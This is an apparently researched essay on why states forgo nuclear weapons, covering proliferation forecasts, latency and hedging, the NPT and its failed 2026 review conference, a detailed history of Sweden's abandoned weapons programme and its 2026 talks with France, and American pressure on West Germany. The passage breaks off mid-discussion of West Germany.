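# Why states forgo nuclear weapons: security, domestic politics and norms

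## What it means for a state to forgo nuclear weapons

Nuclear restraint means that a state does not acquire nuclear weapons although it plausibly could, whether or not it ever started a programme. Restraint is more common than acquisition. Nine states have nuclear weapons in December 2026: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) cites an estimate that by the mid-1990s about thirty countries had the industry and scientists to build them in a crash programme. Some non-nuclear states never tried, while others worked towards a bomb for years, or in a few cases decades, before stopping. South Africa went further, completing six bombs before dismantling them.

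In the early 1960s the US government feared that many more states would acquire nuclear weapons. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and made the figures conditional ("unless we are successful"), so they were a warning as much as a forecast.

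The speech drew on a secret study by the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), a review of the declassified American estimates, reproduces the study's main table. McNamara thought that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built one, though only China and Israel did so by 1973, so the list was more accurate than its reputation suggests. He was further off in expecting that falling costs would then let many more countries follow.

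McNamara's table also shows that the ability to build a bomb and the desire for one were only loosely related. He put Canada one or two years from a first test and rated its motivation "very low". Egypt had a moderate to high motivation but was more than ten years away. In their secret estimates, the intelligence agencies were less alarmed than the president. In June 1963 they judged that eight countries besides France had the resources for a nuclear force, but that probably only China had begun a weapons programme. In 1966 they expected only India to start one in the next several years, though by Lavoy's account India had already been working on one covertly for a decade. Papers published by the Wilson Center show that State Department analysts at first thought West Germany and even Sweden likely to go nuclear, but that by 1964 an interagency estimate called a German bomb unlikely, citing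 public opinion, the attitudes of leaders, safeguards and agreements with allies.

In 1985, the US National Intelligence Council concluded that the incentives to build nuclear weapons had "not been as strong as once thought" and that the costs had risen. These findings suggest two separate explanations: most governments may never have much wanted the bomb, or other governments may have made it too costly. Lavoy leans towards the second, writing that the spread slowed because the Johnson administration made stopping it a priority, but he states this in a single sentence without arguing for it.

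### What a programme needs

A weapons programme needs fissile material, a design that makes the material explode, and an aircraft or missile to carry the weapon. The material is usually the hardest part to obtain. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use, or the roughly 90 per cent that bomb designers want. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, given more time or a different arrangement. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing separates it chemically from the used fuel. A government can therefore truthfully say that it wants enrichment to supply its power stations, or reprocessing to recycle its fuel, and still acquire most of what a bomb requires. Rockets and aircraft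 also have other uses, but the design work, especially on the shaped explosives that compress the core, is hard to pass off as something else.

Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that nuclear power programmes seldom lead to nuclear weapons. A power programme makes outsiders more likely to detect a parallel weapons effort, and it gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Miller attributes much of this to people who feared that reactors would spread the bomb and so put controls in place, which helped prevent what they feared.

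The capacity to build nuclear weapons is called latency, which Pilat (2014), in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, defines as having many or all of the necessary technologies, materials and skills "without full operational weaponization". Latency does not show what a government intends, but a government can use it to try to deter attack. Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč announced in 1977 that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked, and that whether it had to do so depended on others. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small reprocessing facility at the time, but no bomb. Fuhrmann thinks such threats can make a state safer, though they face serious obstacles and can also provoke instability.

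### The stages, and who stopped where

Scholars usually divide progress towards a nuclear weapon into three stages. A state explores when its officials seriously examine whether to have a weapons programme, pursues when the government launches one, and acquires when it has a weapon it can deliver. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts thirty-one countries that at least explored and ten that acquired. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Ukraine is not among them; it had Soviet warheads on its soil in 1991 but had not built any. The number of states that pursued weapons is less settled. One published summary of Bleek's paper gives seventeen, and another summary gives sixteen.

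The table lists the main states that started work on nuclear weapons and then stopped. The dates for Algeria, Argentina and Australia come from the case notes in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014), and the entry for Egypt follows Lavoy. The other dates are conventional and approximate.

| State | Weapons-related work | Furthest stage | Where codings differ |
|---|---|---|---|
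| Sweden | 1945–1972 | Explored or pursued | Whether weapons research counts as a programme without a decision to build |
| Switzerland | 1945–1969 | Explored | A study committee lasted until 1988 |
| Yugoslavia | 1950s to early 1960s; 1974–1987 | Explored or pursued | Whether the work ever amounted to a full programme |
| Australia | 1956–1961 | Explored | Official interest revived in the late 1960s |
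| Egypt | Early 1960s–1967 | Explored | How much it did beyond asking Moscow and Beijing for weapons |
| Taiwan | Late 1960s–1988 | Pursued | One programme or two |
| Argentina | 1968–1990 | Disputed | Whether it wanted weapons at all |
| South Korea | 1970 to late 1970s | Pursued | End dates run from the mid-1970s to about 1981 |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | Pursued | How serious the early work was |
| Brazil | 1970s–1990 | Disputed | Whether the armed forces wanted a bomb or only the option |
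| Iraq | 1970s–1991 | Pursued | Whether an end forced by war and inspectors is a reversal |
| South Africa | Early 1970s–1989 | Acquired | Start dates run from 1971 to 1974 |
| Algeria | 1983–1993 | Explored | Whether its reactor work had a military purpose |

A single line of such a table can depend on a questionable judgement. Monteiro and Debs start Argentina's military programme in 1968, because a pilot reprocessing plant began work that year, and end it in 1990, because Argentina and Brazil then issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Yet in the same pages they argue that Argentina wanted autonomy and energy, and faced no significant threat to arm against. By their own account, the programme may never have been aimed at weapons. Disputes like this matter a good deal to the statistical studies, which have few cases.

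### Reversal and hedging

Much of the vocabulary for these cases comes from Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former defence official. CISAC's *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again* reports that he uses "nuclear reversal" to mean a government's decision to slow or stop an officially sanctioned weapons programme. More often, the term covers only stopping a programme or giving up an existing arsenal. It does not apply to countries that never sanctioned a programme, although they can show restraint.

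In *Never Say Never Again* (winter 2002–03), Levite asked why the "nightmare proliferation scenarios" of the 1960s had not come true. Part of the answer was that many states neither built a bomb nor renounced it, but kept the ability to build one fairly quickly. Levite called this nuclear hedging. A government can hedge by collecting technology while it puts off the decision to build. It can also hedge after halting a weapons programme, by keeping the physicists employed and the reactor or enrichment plant running under a civilian agency. From abroad this may look the same as full renunciation, but the government keeps the option of building a bomb.

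It is hard to say how long a state that has forgone nuclear weapons would take to build them if it changed its mind. Sagan, in a later chapter on latency, complains that political scientists have often ignored the technical facts that govern how fast a state can get the bomb, while technical writers have ignored the politics. The difference between five weeks and five years matters a great deal, both to a neighbour deciding whether to trust the state's decision and to a government wondering what it has given up.

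Japan shows how hard it can be to tell latency from hedging. It reprocesses spent fuel and owns tonnes of separated plutonium. Since 1967 it has also professed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let others bring them in. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi still calls the principles government policy but has left open how the security documents due by the end of the year will word them. Whether Japan is hedging depends on what its leaders intend to do with the plutonium, and leaders who were hedging would have little reason to say so.

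Levite gave most of the credit for restraint to the United States, which he said had created a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo the bomb or rein in their programmes. He added that a few of them might change their minds under some circumstances. He later came to doubt part of the puzzle, arguing in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) that intelligence estimates and the scholarship that drew on them had read weapons intent into ambiguous activity, largely because analysts never seriously considered other motives for it. If that is right, some of the states in the table had little to reverse, and American policy had fewer successes than the earlier article suggested.

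### The treaty

The main legal commitment to forgo nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any. They also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and receive access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange. Sagan pointed out that by promoting reactors, the treaty increases the number of states that could build a bomb.

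A state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X requires it to give three months' notice and to state that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state itself decides whether this is so. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Many of the states that mattered most stayed out of the NPT in its first years. An article on the history site Bunk lists Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among them. All but India, Israel and Pakistan have since joined. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, and it now has 191 parties.

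Every five years or so, the members review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, as had those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three failures in a row were unprecedented, though he thinks the delegates came remarkably close to agreement. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the main obstacle was a clause declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the clause, but Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", never put the text forward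 for adoption.

The members' legal obligations remain, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the members meet again in 2031. The dispute that blocked the final document probably threatens restraint more than the lack of a document does. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which is what the system is supposed to do. Then two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed the facilities of Iran, a member without nuclear weapons. A government weighing its own options could conclude either that cheating is dangerous or that being unarmed is. Nakamitsu also warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their commitments while they neglected disarmament. The nuclear powers have little disarmament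 to show. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons has 75 parties, as Asagiri notes, and none of them is nuclear-armed.

### Three explanations

Most of the literature sorts the possible causes of restraint under three headings, a division that goes back to Sagan's article of 1996.

According to the security explanation, states seek nuclear weapons when they face a grave military threat, above all from a nuclear-armed rival, and have no other way to meet it. They forgo them when the threat is slight or when a powerful ally, usually one with nuclear weapons, has promised to defend them. If this is right, a state should give up its weapons programme shortly after a change abroad, such as a rival's collapse, a firmer promise from its ally, or the ally's threat to withdraw protection unless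 the programme stops.

According to the domestic-politics explanation, the decision depends on who inside the state gains from a weapons programme, whether scientists seeking budgets, officers seeking a new role or politicians seeking votes. A reversal should come soon after a new leader or coalition takes power, or after the bomb's backers lose influence, and it can come even if foreign threats have not changed.

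In the norm-based explanation, the bomb is a symbol, and governments build or renounce it according to what they believe a modern, legitimate or respected state does. A norm here is a shared standard that people follow not only because they fear punishment. That belief should change before a government reverses its nuclear policy, and the change may be visible in a public argument about the country's identity or in a new treaty that gives renunciation some prestige.

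These predictions are hard to test because the events often happen together and the evidence about motives is poor. Weapons programmes are secret, and even well-funded intelligence agencies have limited information about them. In one declassified study published by the Wilson Center, the CIA found no "clear" South African capability to make highly enriched uranium but thought the country was probably preparing a series of nuclear tests. On Iraq, the agency had "no hard evidence" of intent and relied on the argument that a bomb would suit a state with regional ambitions.

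Testimony comes after the decision and has its own slant. President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in March 1993 that his predecessors had built their bombs because of Soviet expansion, Cuban troops in Angola and the country's isolation, and that these threats had since receded. This may well be true, but it is also about the most respectable reason a government could give for having secretly built six atomic bombs.

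Scholars also tend to reason backwards from the outcome. Knowing that India built the bomb, they can point to its 1962 war with China and the Chinese nuclear test of 1964, and conclude that India was bound to follow. But McNamara's 1963 table listed both India's and Japan's motivation as dependent on China, and after China tested, only India built a weapon. Security may explain the difference, since Japan had an American guarantee and India did not. But such explanations are easy to find once the result is known, because almost any country has some threat that could explain a bomb and some friend that could explain the lack of one. A better test is whether the decision-makers were worrying about that threat, or counting on that friend, in the months before they decided. This requires their private papers, which few governments have opened.

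## Sweden's nuclear weapons programme and its end, 1945–1972

Sweden is one of the few countries that have opened many of these papers. In 1998 it agreed to give IAEA inspectors wider access to its nuclear sites. Its nuclear regulator went further than the agreement required and asked a historian, Thomas Jonter, to find out what the country had done. For *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), Jonter worked through the archive of the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA), which had done the weapons research. Some files were still secret, though he believed he had seen everything he needed. The archive covers plutonium much better than politics, and at several points Jonter admits that he does not know what ministers were thinking.

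### A reactor for power and plutonium

FOA was four months old when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Eleven days later, the Swedish supreme commander's representative asked it for an account of the new weapon. The researchers' main task was to learn how to protect the country against atomic attack, but from the start they also studied whether Sweden could make a bomb. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for power and take the plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American approach, in which plutonium for bombs had come first and civilian power would be the by-product. Sweden followed Ljunggren's approach for most of the next twenty years.

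In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop the reactors, and in 1949 the company and FOA agreed to share their results. In its first full study, in 1948, FOA preferred plutonium to enriched uranium, which its researchers thought far too complex and costly to make. They expected a first bomb to take at least eight years. In 1950 the head of the physics department, Torsten Magnusson, estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 50 kg of plutonium. By 1955, after the Americans had released declassified data at a conference in Geneva, FOA was assuming 6 kg, in a bomb that weighed only about 100 kg.

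Sweden chose heavy-water reactors because it did not want to depend on other countries. These reactors need a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction, but heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, absorbs very few. Sweden could therefore use uranium from its own shales, without an enrichment plant or foreign fuel. It could also make plutonium suitable for bombs by removing the fuel early. Fuel left in a reactor for long accumulates plutonium-240, an isotope that can start a bomb's chain reaction too soon, and FOA wanted plutonium containing no more than 2 per cent of it. Because frequent refuelling is inconvenient in a power station, AB Atomenergi advised building a separate reactor for weapons in January 1958. By then, the plan to produce both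 power and weapons plutonium in the same reactors was already less economical than it had looked.

The supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons in 1954. He wanted them mainly to fight off an invasion, though he thought they might also deter one. Sweden belonged to no alliance, so no nuclear power had promised to defend it. The defence research institute, FOA, eventually planned for about 100 tactical weapons, small bombs for use against invading forces and the ports they sailed from. The Lansen attack aircraft was the most likely to carry them. From 1956, FOA researchers set off conventional charges of up to 36 tons to study blast effects. Swedish officials also asked the United States about buying American nuclear weapons, but it would not sell them to a country with which it had no defence agreement.

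### Keeping the option open

In July 1958 FOA had two research programmes ready for parliament to choose between. The device programme, meant to lead to a bomb, would employ 395 people, cost about 120 million kronor up to 1965 and produce a prototype in 1966. The protection programme, on how to survive and fight against an enemy with nuclear weapons, would employ 283 people and cost 100 million. Tage Erlander's Social Democratic government recommended the protection programme and said it was too early to decide about weapons. Parliament agreed.

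The two programmes overlapped more than their names suggest, because planning a defence against a weapon requires knowing how it works. The protection researchers were also to handle plutonium, though not of weapons grade. The government called its policy "freedom of action", which meant postponing the decision on whether to build a weapon while keeping the knowledge needed to build one. This was an early case of what Levite later called hedging.

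In a 1960 directive, the government forbade FOA to do research intended to lay the technical or economic groundwork for making nuclear weapons. That spring and summer, AB Atomenergi gave FOA the detailed plans it had requested for a Swedish plutonium factory, including costs and staffing. The government dropped the ban from its directives in 1962.

In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had deceived parliament about the nuclear weapons programme. The government appointed an official, Olof Forssberg, to investigate, and he concluded in 1987 that FOA had always obeyed its instructions. Jonter disagrees with both. In response to Larsson, he points out that parliament's defence committee had the right to read the secret papers, so most members of parliament were ignorant partly because they had not asked. Contrary to Forssberg,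 he finds that FOA overstepped its limits on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962. He also thinks the government adopted the term "protection research" largely to escape criticism.

A working group produced the most thorough plan in February 1962 for the supreme commander's next defence review. It recommended acquiring the weapons gradually. A hundred weapons would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, depending on the reactor and the delivery systems, or about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975. The first could be ready in 1972, six years later than planners had thought in 1959, because the civilian reactors were running late.

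By then American trade policy was undermining the plan. The group wanted to take the plutonium from Marviken, a large heavy-water power reactor that AB Atomenergi was designing. But the United States was selling enriched uranium at prices Swedish natural uranium could not match, and buyers of the American fuel had to accept inspections and promise not to use it for weapons. A smaller reactor at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, could in theory have produced enough plutonium for two bombs a year, but it used American heavy water, which a 1956 cooperation agreement barred Sweden from using for weapons.

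In January 1963 the FOA chemist Jan Rydberg asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the low price of uranium was a political tactic. Seaborg said it was not, and asked whether Sweden was planning to build nuclear weapons. Rydberg replied that there was no such programme, though the protection research would be useful if Sweden ever wanted one. Jonter wrote in 2001 that the price cut was "presumably" part of an American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and made the same claim without "presumably" in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019).

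In 1965 Swedish commanders acknowledged that the civilian reactors were going ahead without regard to military needs. A bomb would now require its own reactor, reprocessing plant and budget. They proposed spending about 50 million kronor on design work and stocks of raw materials to keep the bomb a realistic option. FOA asked for 6 million in the next budget, but the government refused and gave it 3 million for other kinds of defence research. Jonter dates the practical end of the weapons plans to this refusal in 1966, because without such preparations Sweden could no longer build the weapons at a reasonable cost or in a reasonable time.

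Formal steps followed in 1968, when parliament approved a defence bill stating that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. The government signed the NPT on 19 August that year and ratified it in January 1970. FOA moved staff and equipment into materials research, and by 1972 it had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. It eventually poured away its last few kilograms of heavy water, which Swedish planners had spent fifteen years trying to obtain in quantity.

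### How close Sweden came

The archives do not support Larsson's claim that Sweden was six months from its first bomb in 1965. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, no finished delivery system and too little heavy water free of foreign inspection. FOA used about 0.7 kg of plutonium in its entire history, little more than a tenth of what it thought a single bomb required. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, puts Sweden "within a few years" of producing weapons by the end of the period.

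In his 2001 study, Jonter estimated that Sweden could probably have built its first weapon within two years of a decision. He took the figure from a classification by the political scientist Stephen Meyer, who allowed two years for states with an advanced nuclear industry. This seems too short for Sweden, because Meyer's advanced states already had either an enrichment plant or a reactor with some means of reprocessing its fuel. Swedish planners in 1961 allowed four years for building a reprocessing plant, and in 1965 the military expected production to begin five and a half years after a decision. The publisher of Jonter's 2016 book, *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*, describes Sweden as "very close to putting a bomb together", which is more accurate about its scientific knowledge than about the facilities it had built.

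Jonter also argues that Sweden reached latent capability in 1955, two years earlier than Meyer thought. In a study that year, FOA estimated that a first weapon would take eight to ten years, or perhaps six at a faster pace. If Sweden had latent capability in both 1955 and 1965, the term covers very different stages of progress towards a bomb.

Sweden may not have had a nuclear weapons programme at all. In 2001 Jonter said that it did not, since no government ever decided to build the weapons, but in 2019 he wrote that Sweden had formally abandoned "its nuclear weapons program". Scholars who code Sweden as having explored nuclear weapons may agree on all the facts with those who say it pursued them.

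### Protection without an alliance

If security explains the outcome, either the Soviet threat should have shrunk before 1966 or Sweden should have found other protection. The threat remained. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia within two days of Sweden signing the NPT, and Sweden still ratified the treaty.

The case that American protection influenced Sweden's decision is stronger, though it rests on an inference. In April 1960 the US National Security Council decided that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be ready to help defend it, acting with NATO or through the UN. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this resolution. But he thinks Swedish commanders noticed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the American nuclear umbrella now covered them. In his view, this made it easier for them and for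 the Conservative Party to give up the bomb. Debs and Monteiro therefore treat Sweden as a state with a loose ally.

The belief that the United States would help Sweden may have been a cause of the decision to forgo the bomb or an excuse for it. Officers who already preferred to spend the money on aircraft had a reason to believe it. A neutral government could hardly write down that it was counting on the United States, so the lack of a record proves little. The archives do show that Sweden depended on the United States. In the late 1950s Washington let Sweden buy and manufacture American missiles, and by 1960 it had a firm policy of opposing a Swedish bomb. Jonter writes that this dependence gave the Americans leverage, but does not describe an ultimatum.

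Swedish officers were also becoming less sure what the weapons were for. In the 1950s they had followed the American doctrine that a war would begin with massive nuclear strikes. When the Kennedy administration turned away from that doctrine, they began to reconsider their own plans. By the mid-1960s they assumed that an attack on Sweden would be part of a larger European war, that the Soviet Union could spare only some of its forces for the north, and that good conventional forces might be enough to stop them. The Baltic ports that made the most military sense as targets also lay next to towns, so even a small bomb would have killed many civilians and invited retaliation.

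Erlander reached a similar view, telling his foreign minister, Östen Undén, in 1961 that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce both national and international security. This security argument does not depend on an American guarantee. Its weakness as an explanation is that Sweden had been just as exposed in the mid-1950s, when Erlander favoured the bomb.

### The party, the public and the air force

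Domestic politics explains the timing better, beginning with the decision to wait. The Social Democrats first formally discussed the bomb at a party board meeting in February 1956. The leaders were divided over whether Sweden should have it. The Federation of Social Democratic Women, under Inga Thorsson, strongly opposed it, and Thorsson told the board that her organisation would say so in public. Erlander proposed postponing the decision, arguing that the scientists did not yet know enough and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between Washington and Moscow. The board agreed to wait until 1958. Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, walked out in protest.

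Erlander had studied physics at university and discussed the subject with Niels Bohr. He later wrote that he "needed considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a position. He began to have doubts in 1957 but kept them to himself, even among his party's leaders. Because he stayed out of the argument, opponents of the bomb within his party were free to campaign. Churches, trade unions and temperance societies joined them. In 1958 a group of 21 writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that led to a national campaign, the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons. Its organisers barred communists from speaking so that nobody could dismiss it as a Soviet front.

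Support for acquiring nuclear weapons fell from 40 per cent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 to 69 per cent. In 1958, Erlander was worried about splitting his party, but voters did not force the government's decision, as supporters may still have outnumbered opponents. Public opposition mattered more afterwards, because it made asking parliament for a wider programme look steadily riskier.

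Support for the bomb also fell within the armed forces. The army and the navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money and feared for their own budgets. The air force had doubts too, because it was paying for a new combat aircraft, the Viggen, and a nuclear programme might mean fewer of them or none. The bomb would take only 5 per cent of the defence budget, but the money had to come out of some service's plans. Swedlund retired in 1961, and his successor cared less about the bomb. By 1965 the supreme commander's office was calling it a political matter and asking only for money to continue research.

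Sweden's reversal does not fit the simplest domestic-politics explanation, in which a new leader or coalition changes the policy. Erlander was prime minister from 1946 to 1969, and his party governed throughout. He changed his mind in office, and his postponement of the decision gave opponents time to organise while costs rose. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's "skillful management". That is plausible for 1958, when a more impatient leader could have chosen the device programme. By 1966 Erlander had much less to manage, because the generals were no longer pressing for a bomb and the civilian reactors could no longer supply one cheaply.

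### Disarmament before and after the decision

Sweden later became one of the most active advocates of nuclear disarmament, and the order of events partly supports the view that this commitment influenced its decision to forgo nuclear weapons. Sweden was already promoting disarmament before the refusal of 1966. In January 1957, as a new member of the UN Security Council, it proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. Undén promoted disarmament at the UN for several years and influenced opinion at home. He then appointed Alva Myrdal, a sociologist and diplomat, to develop a disarmament programme, and in 1962 she led the Swedish delegation to a new disarmament committee in Geneva. In a paper published in Japanese, Jonter stresses how much political energy the government put into building a legal framework against proliferation while it was reversing its own nuclear policy.

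But in those same years FOA was making plutonium metal in gram quantities and the military was working out the cost of a hundred bombs. Until 1965, Swedish negotiators reportedly had instructions not to raise non-proliferation, because a treaty on it might close Sweden's own nuclear option. So in the early 1960s the government was urging restraint on the great powers while avoiding a promise of its own. A faction that included Thorsson, Undén and eventually Erlander accepted the norm, but the state was not yet bound by it.

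In 1962, Sweden's military planners said the country should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if the world agreed to ban nuclear weapons, and should arm if it did not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Sweden signed in 1968, let five states keep their nuclear weapons, so Sweden gave up its option to build them for less than the planners had asked. This is probably the best evidence that beliefs about nuclear weapons had changed, though a government that no longer much wanted the option would likely have done the same.

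After 1968 the new identity became convenient. Many of FOA's weapons researchers moved into disarmament work, where they advised Swedish diplomats on the technology they had once meant to use. The political scientist Stefan Lindström has suggested that Sweden's new role made it tactless to remind people that leading Social Democrats had once wanted the bomb. So the norm was one side's argument in a party quarrel before the decision and became a national self-image after it. Maria Rost Rublee, whose theory concerns how norms change leaders' minds, gives norms a larger role. Jonter's emphasis has shifted. His 2010 article lists stronger international non-proliferation norms among the causes, along with public opposition, the conflict with civilian nuclear power and American policy. His 2019 summary omits the norms, keeps the other three causes and adds Erlander.

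### Sweden in NATO

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, gaining the formal guarantee it had lacked in Swedlund's day. It soon had reason to wonder how reliable that guarantee was. *Major strategic partnership Macron seals French frigate deal in Sweden* (The Local, 2026) describes European allies as worried about "Washington's wavering commitment" under President Trump while Russia's war in Ukraine continued.

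In January 2026 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson revealed that Sweden had begun talking to France and Britain about nuclear weapons. He told the public broadcaster SVT that Sweden had been "fully involved" in European discussions of the subject since joining NATO (Breaking Defense, *Sweden eyes Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation*, 2026). He said the talks were "not very precise yet" and the French weapons were "uniquely French", though France was open to discussion (RBC-Ukraine, *Sweden seeks nuclear security guarantees from France and UK*, 2026, citing *The Telegraph*).

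France soon made a more definite offer. In a speech on 2 March, President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered more warheads and would allow France's nuclear-capable air forces to deploy temporarily in other countries (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). Kristersson and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that they would join the talks. In their joint statement, they still called NATO membership the foundation of Europe's conventional and nuclear deterrence (Nordic Defence Sector, *Sweden and Denmark in dialogue with France on deterrence*). On 23 April, French and Swedish officials held the first meeting of a nuclear steering group in Paris. The Swedish Prime Minister's Office (2026) said they had agreed on a roadmap but did not describe it (*Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group in Paris*).

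Swedish experts told SVT that cooperation might include exercises in which Swedish forces protect French nuclear-armed aircraft. They thought it could also bring French weapons onto Swedish soil in a grey area between war and peace (Fakti, 2026, *France may deploy nuclear weapons in Sweden*). When Macron visited Sweden around the start of September, he said that Sweden would help to support the French scheme. Kristersson said more generally that Europe needed to take greater responsibility for its own security.

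These talks are about other countries' weapons, and Kristersson's remarks concern French and British protection. A Swedish bomb would breach the NPT. The talks are roughly what the security explanation predicts for a state that doubts its main protector and can find another. They fit less well with the idea that Sweden's identity as a champion of disarmament keeps it away from nuclear weapons altogether. If a norm has survived from the 1960s, it is the narrower one against owning nuclear weapons.

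In October 2026 the Swedish government sent Gripen fighters to NATO's annual nuclear exercise (Regeringskansliet [Swedish Government Offices], *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). In November France and Sweden held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise. Both defence ministries said that it involved no actual nuclear weapons and was not directed at any country (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026). The Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, is due in Paris on 8 December for talks on defence cooperation (Regeringskansliet, *Försvarssamarbetet med Frankrike i fokus när försvarsminister Pål Jonson besöker Paris*, 2026).

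## American pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, from the 1960s to 1988

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan relied far more heavily on the United States than Sweden did, and American officials were much blunter with them than with Sweden. No historian has found an American ultimatum to Sweden, but American officials told each of these three governments at various times that its nuclear ambitions put American loans, reactors or protection at risk.

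The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy finds that twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, which should in theory have removed their need for a bomb. Some of the twelve, including South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany, hosted large American garrisons and American nuclear weapons. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gerzhoy concludes that a protector may have to threaten an ally with abandonment as well as reassure it.

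Miller (2016) explains in *Article Review 50* how a protector can press an ally to give up a nuclear weapons programme. An exposed state can never be sure that its protector's promise to defend it will last, so it has good reason to want both the promise and a bomb. The protector threatens to leave if the ally continues its programme and promises to stay if the ally stops. Whether this works depends on how much the ally needs the protector's forces. A bomb takes years to build, and an ally that lost its protector in the meantime would face its enemy with neither a protector nor a bomb. The promise matters as much as the threat, because a government that expects to lose its protector anyway has little reason to stop.

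A protector can also threaten to withhold loans, reactors or uranium. These threats are easier to believe because carrying them out does not require giving up a military position. But they fail if the ally can buy the same things elsewhere, so the protector has to get other suppliers to withhold them too.

### West Germany and the American garrison

In 1954 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on his country's soil, as part of the agreement that let West Germany rearm and join NATO. The promise did not forbid obtaining weapons made elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 Adenauer's defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, negotiated secretly with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he returned to power in France.

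West Germany already had perhaps the strongest guarantee the United States has given any ally: a treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and a NATO plan that gave its own forces physical access to American nuclear weapons. Miller thinks this is a problem for Monteiro and Debs, who expect an ally to lose interest in the bomb when its protector shares its threats and can deal with them. The United States shared West Germany's one serious threat, the Soviet Union, yet Adenauer's government remained interested. Gerzhoy answers that no guarantee, however strong, could settle what Washington would do in ten or twenty years. Adenauer had some grounds for worry, since the American press reported in 1956 that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the armed forces by 800,000 men.

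The United States could put pressure on West Germany by threatening to withdraw the troops that protected it. The historians Badalassi and Gloriant write that West Germans felt existentially dependent because their country was divided and had no deterrent of its own. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of cooperation with de Gaulle, who was challenging American leadership of the alliance and building a French nuclear force. The Kennedy administration responded by warning that American troops might go home. In May the West German parliament added a preamble to the treaty reaffirming the country's tie to the United States, and in August the government signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, on whose work Gerzhoy builds, sees in these events an unwritten European settlement under which American troops would stay in West Germany, West Germany would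 stay non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

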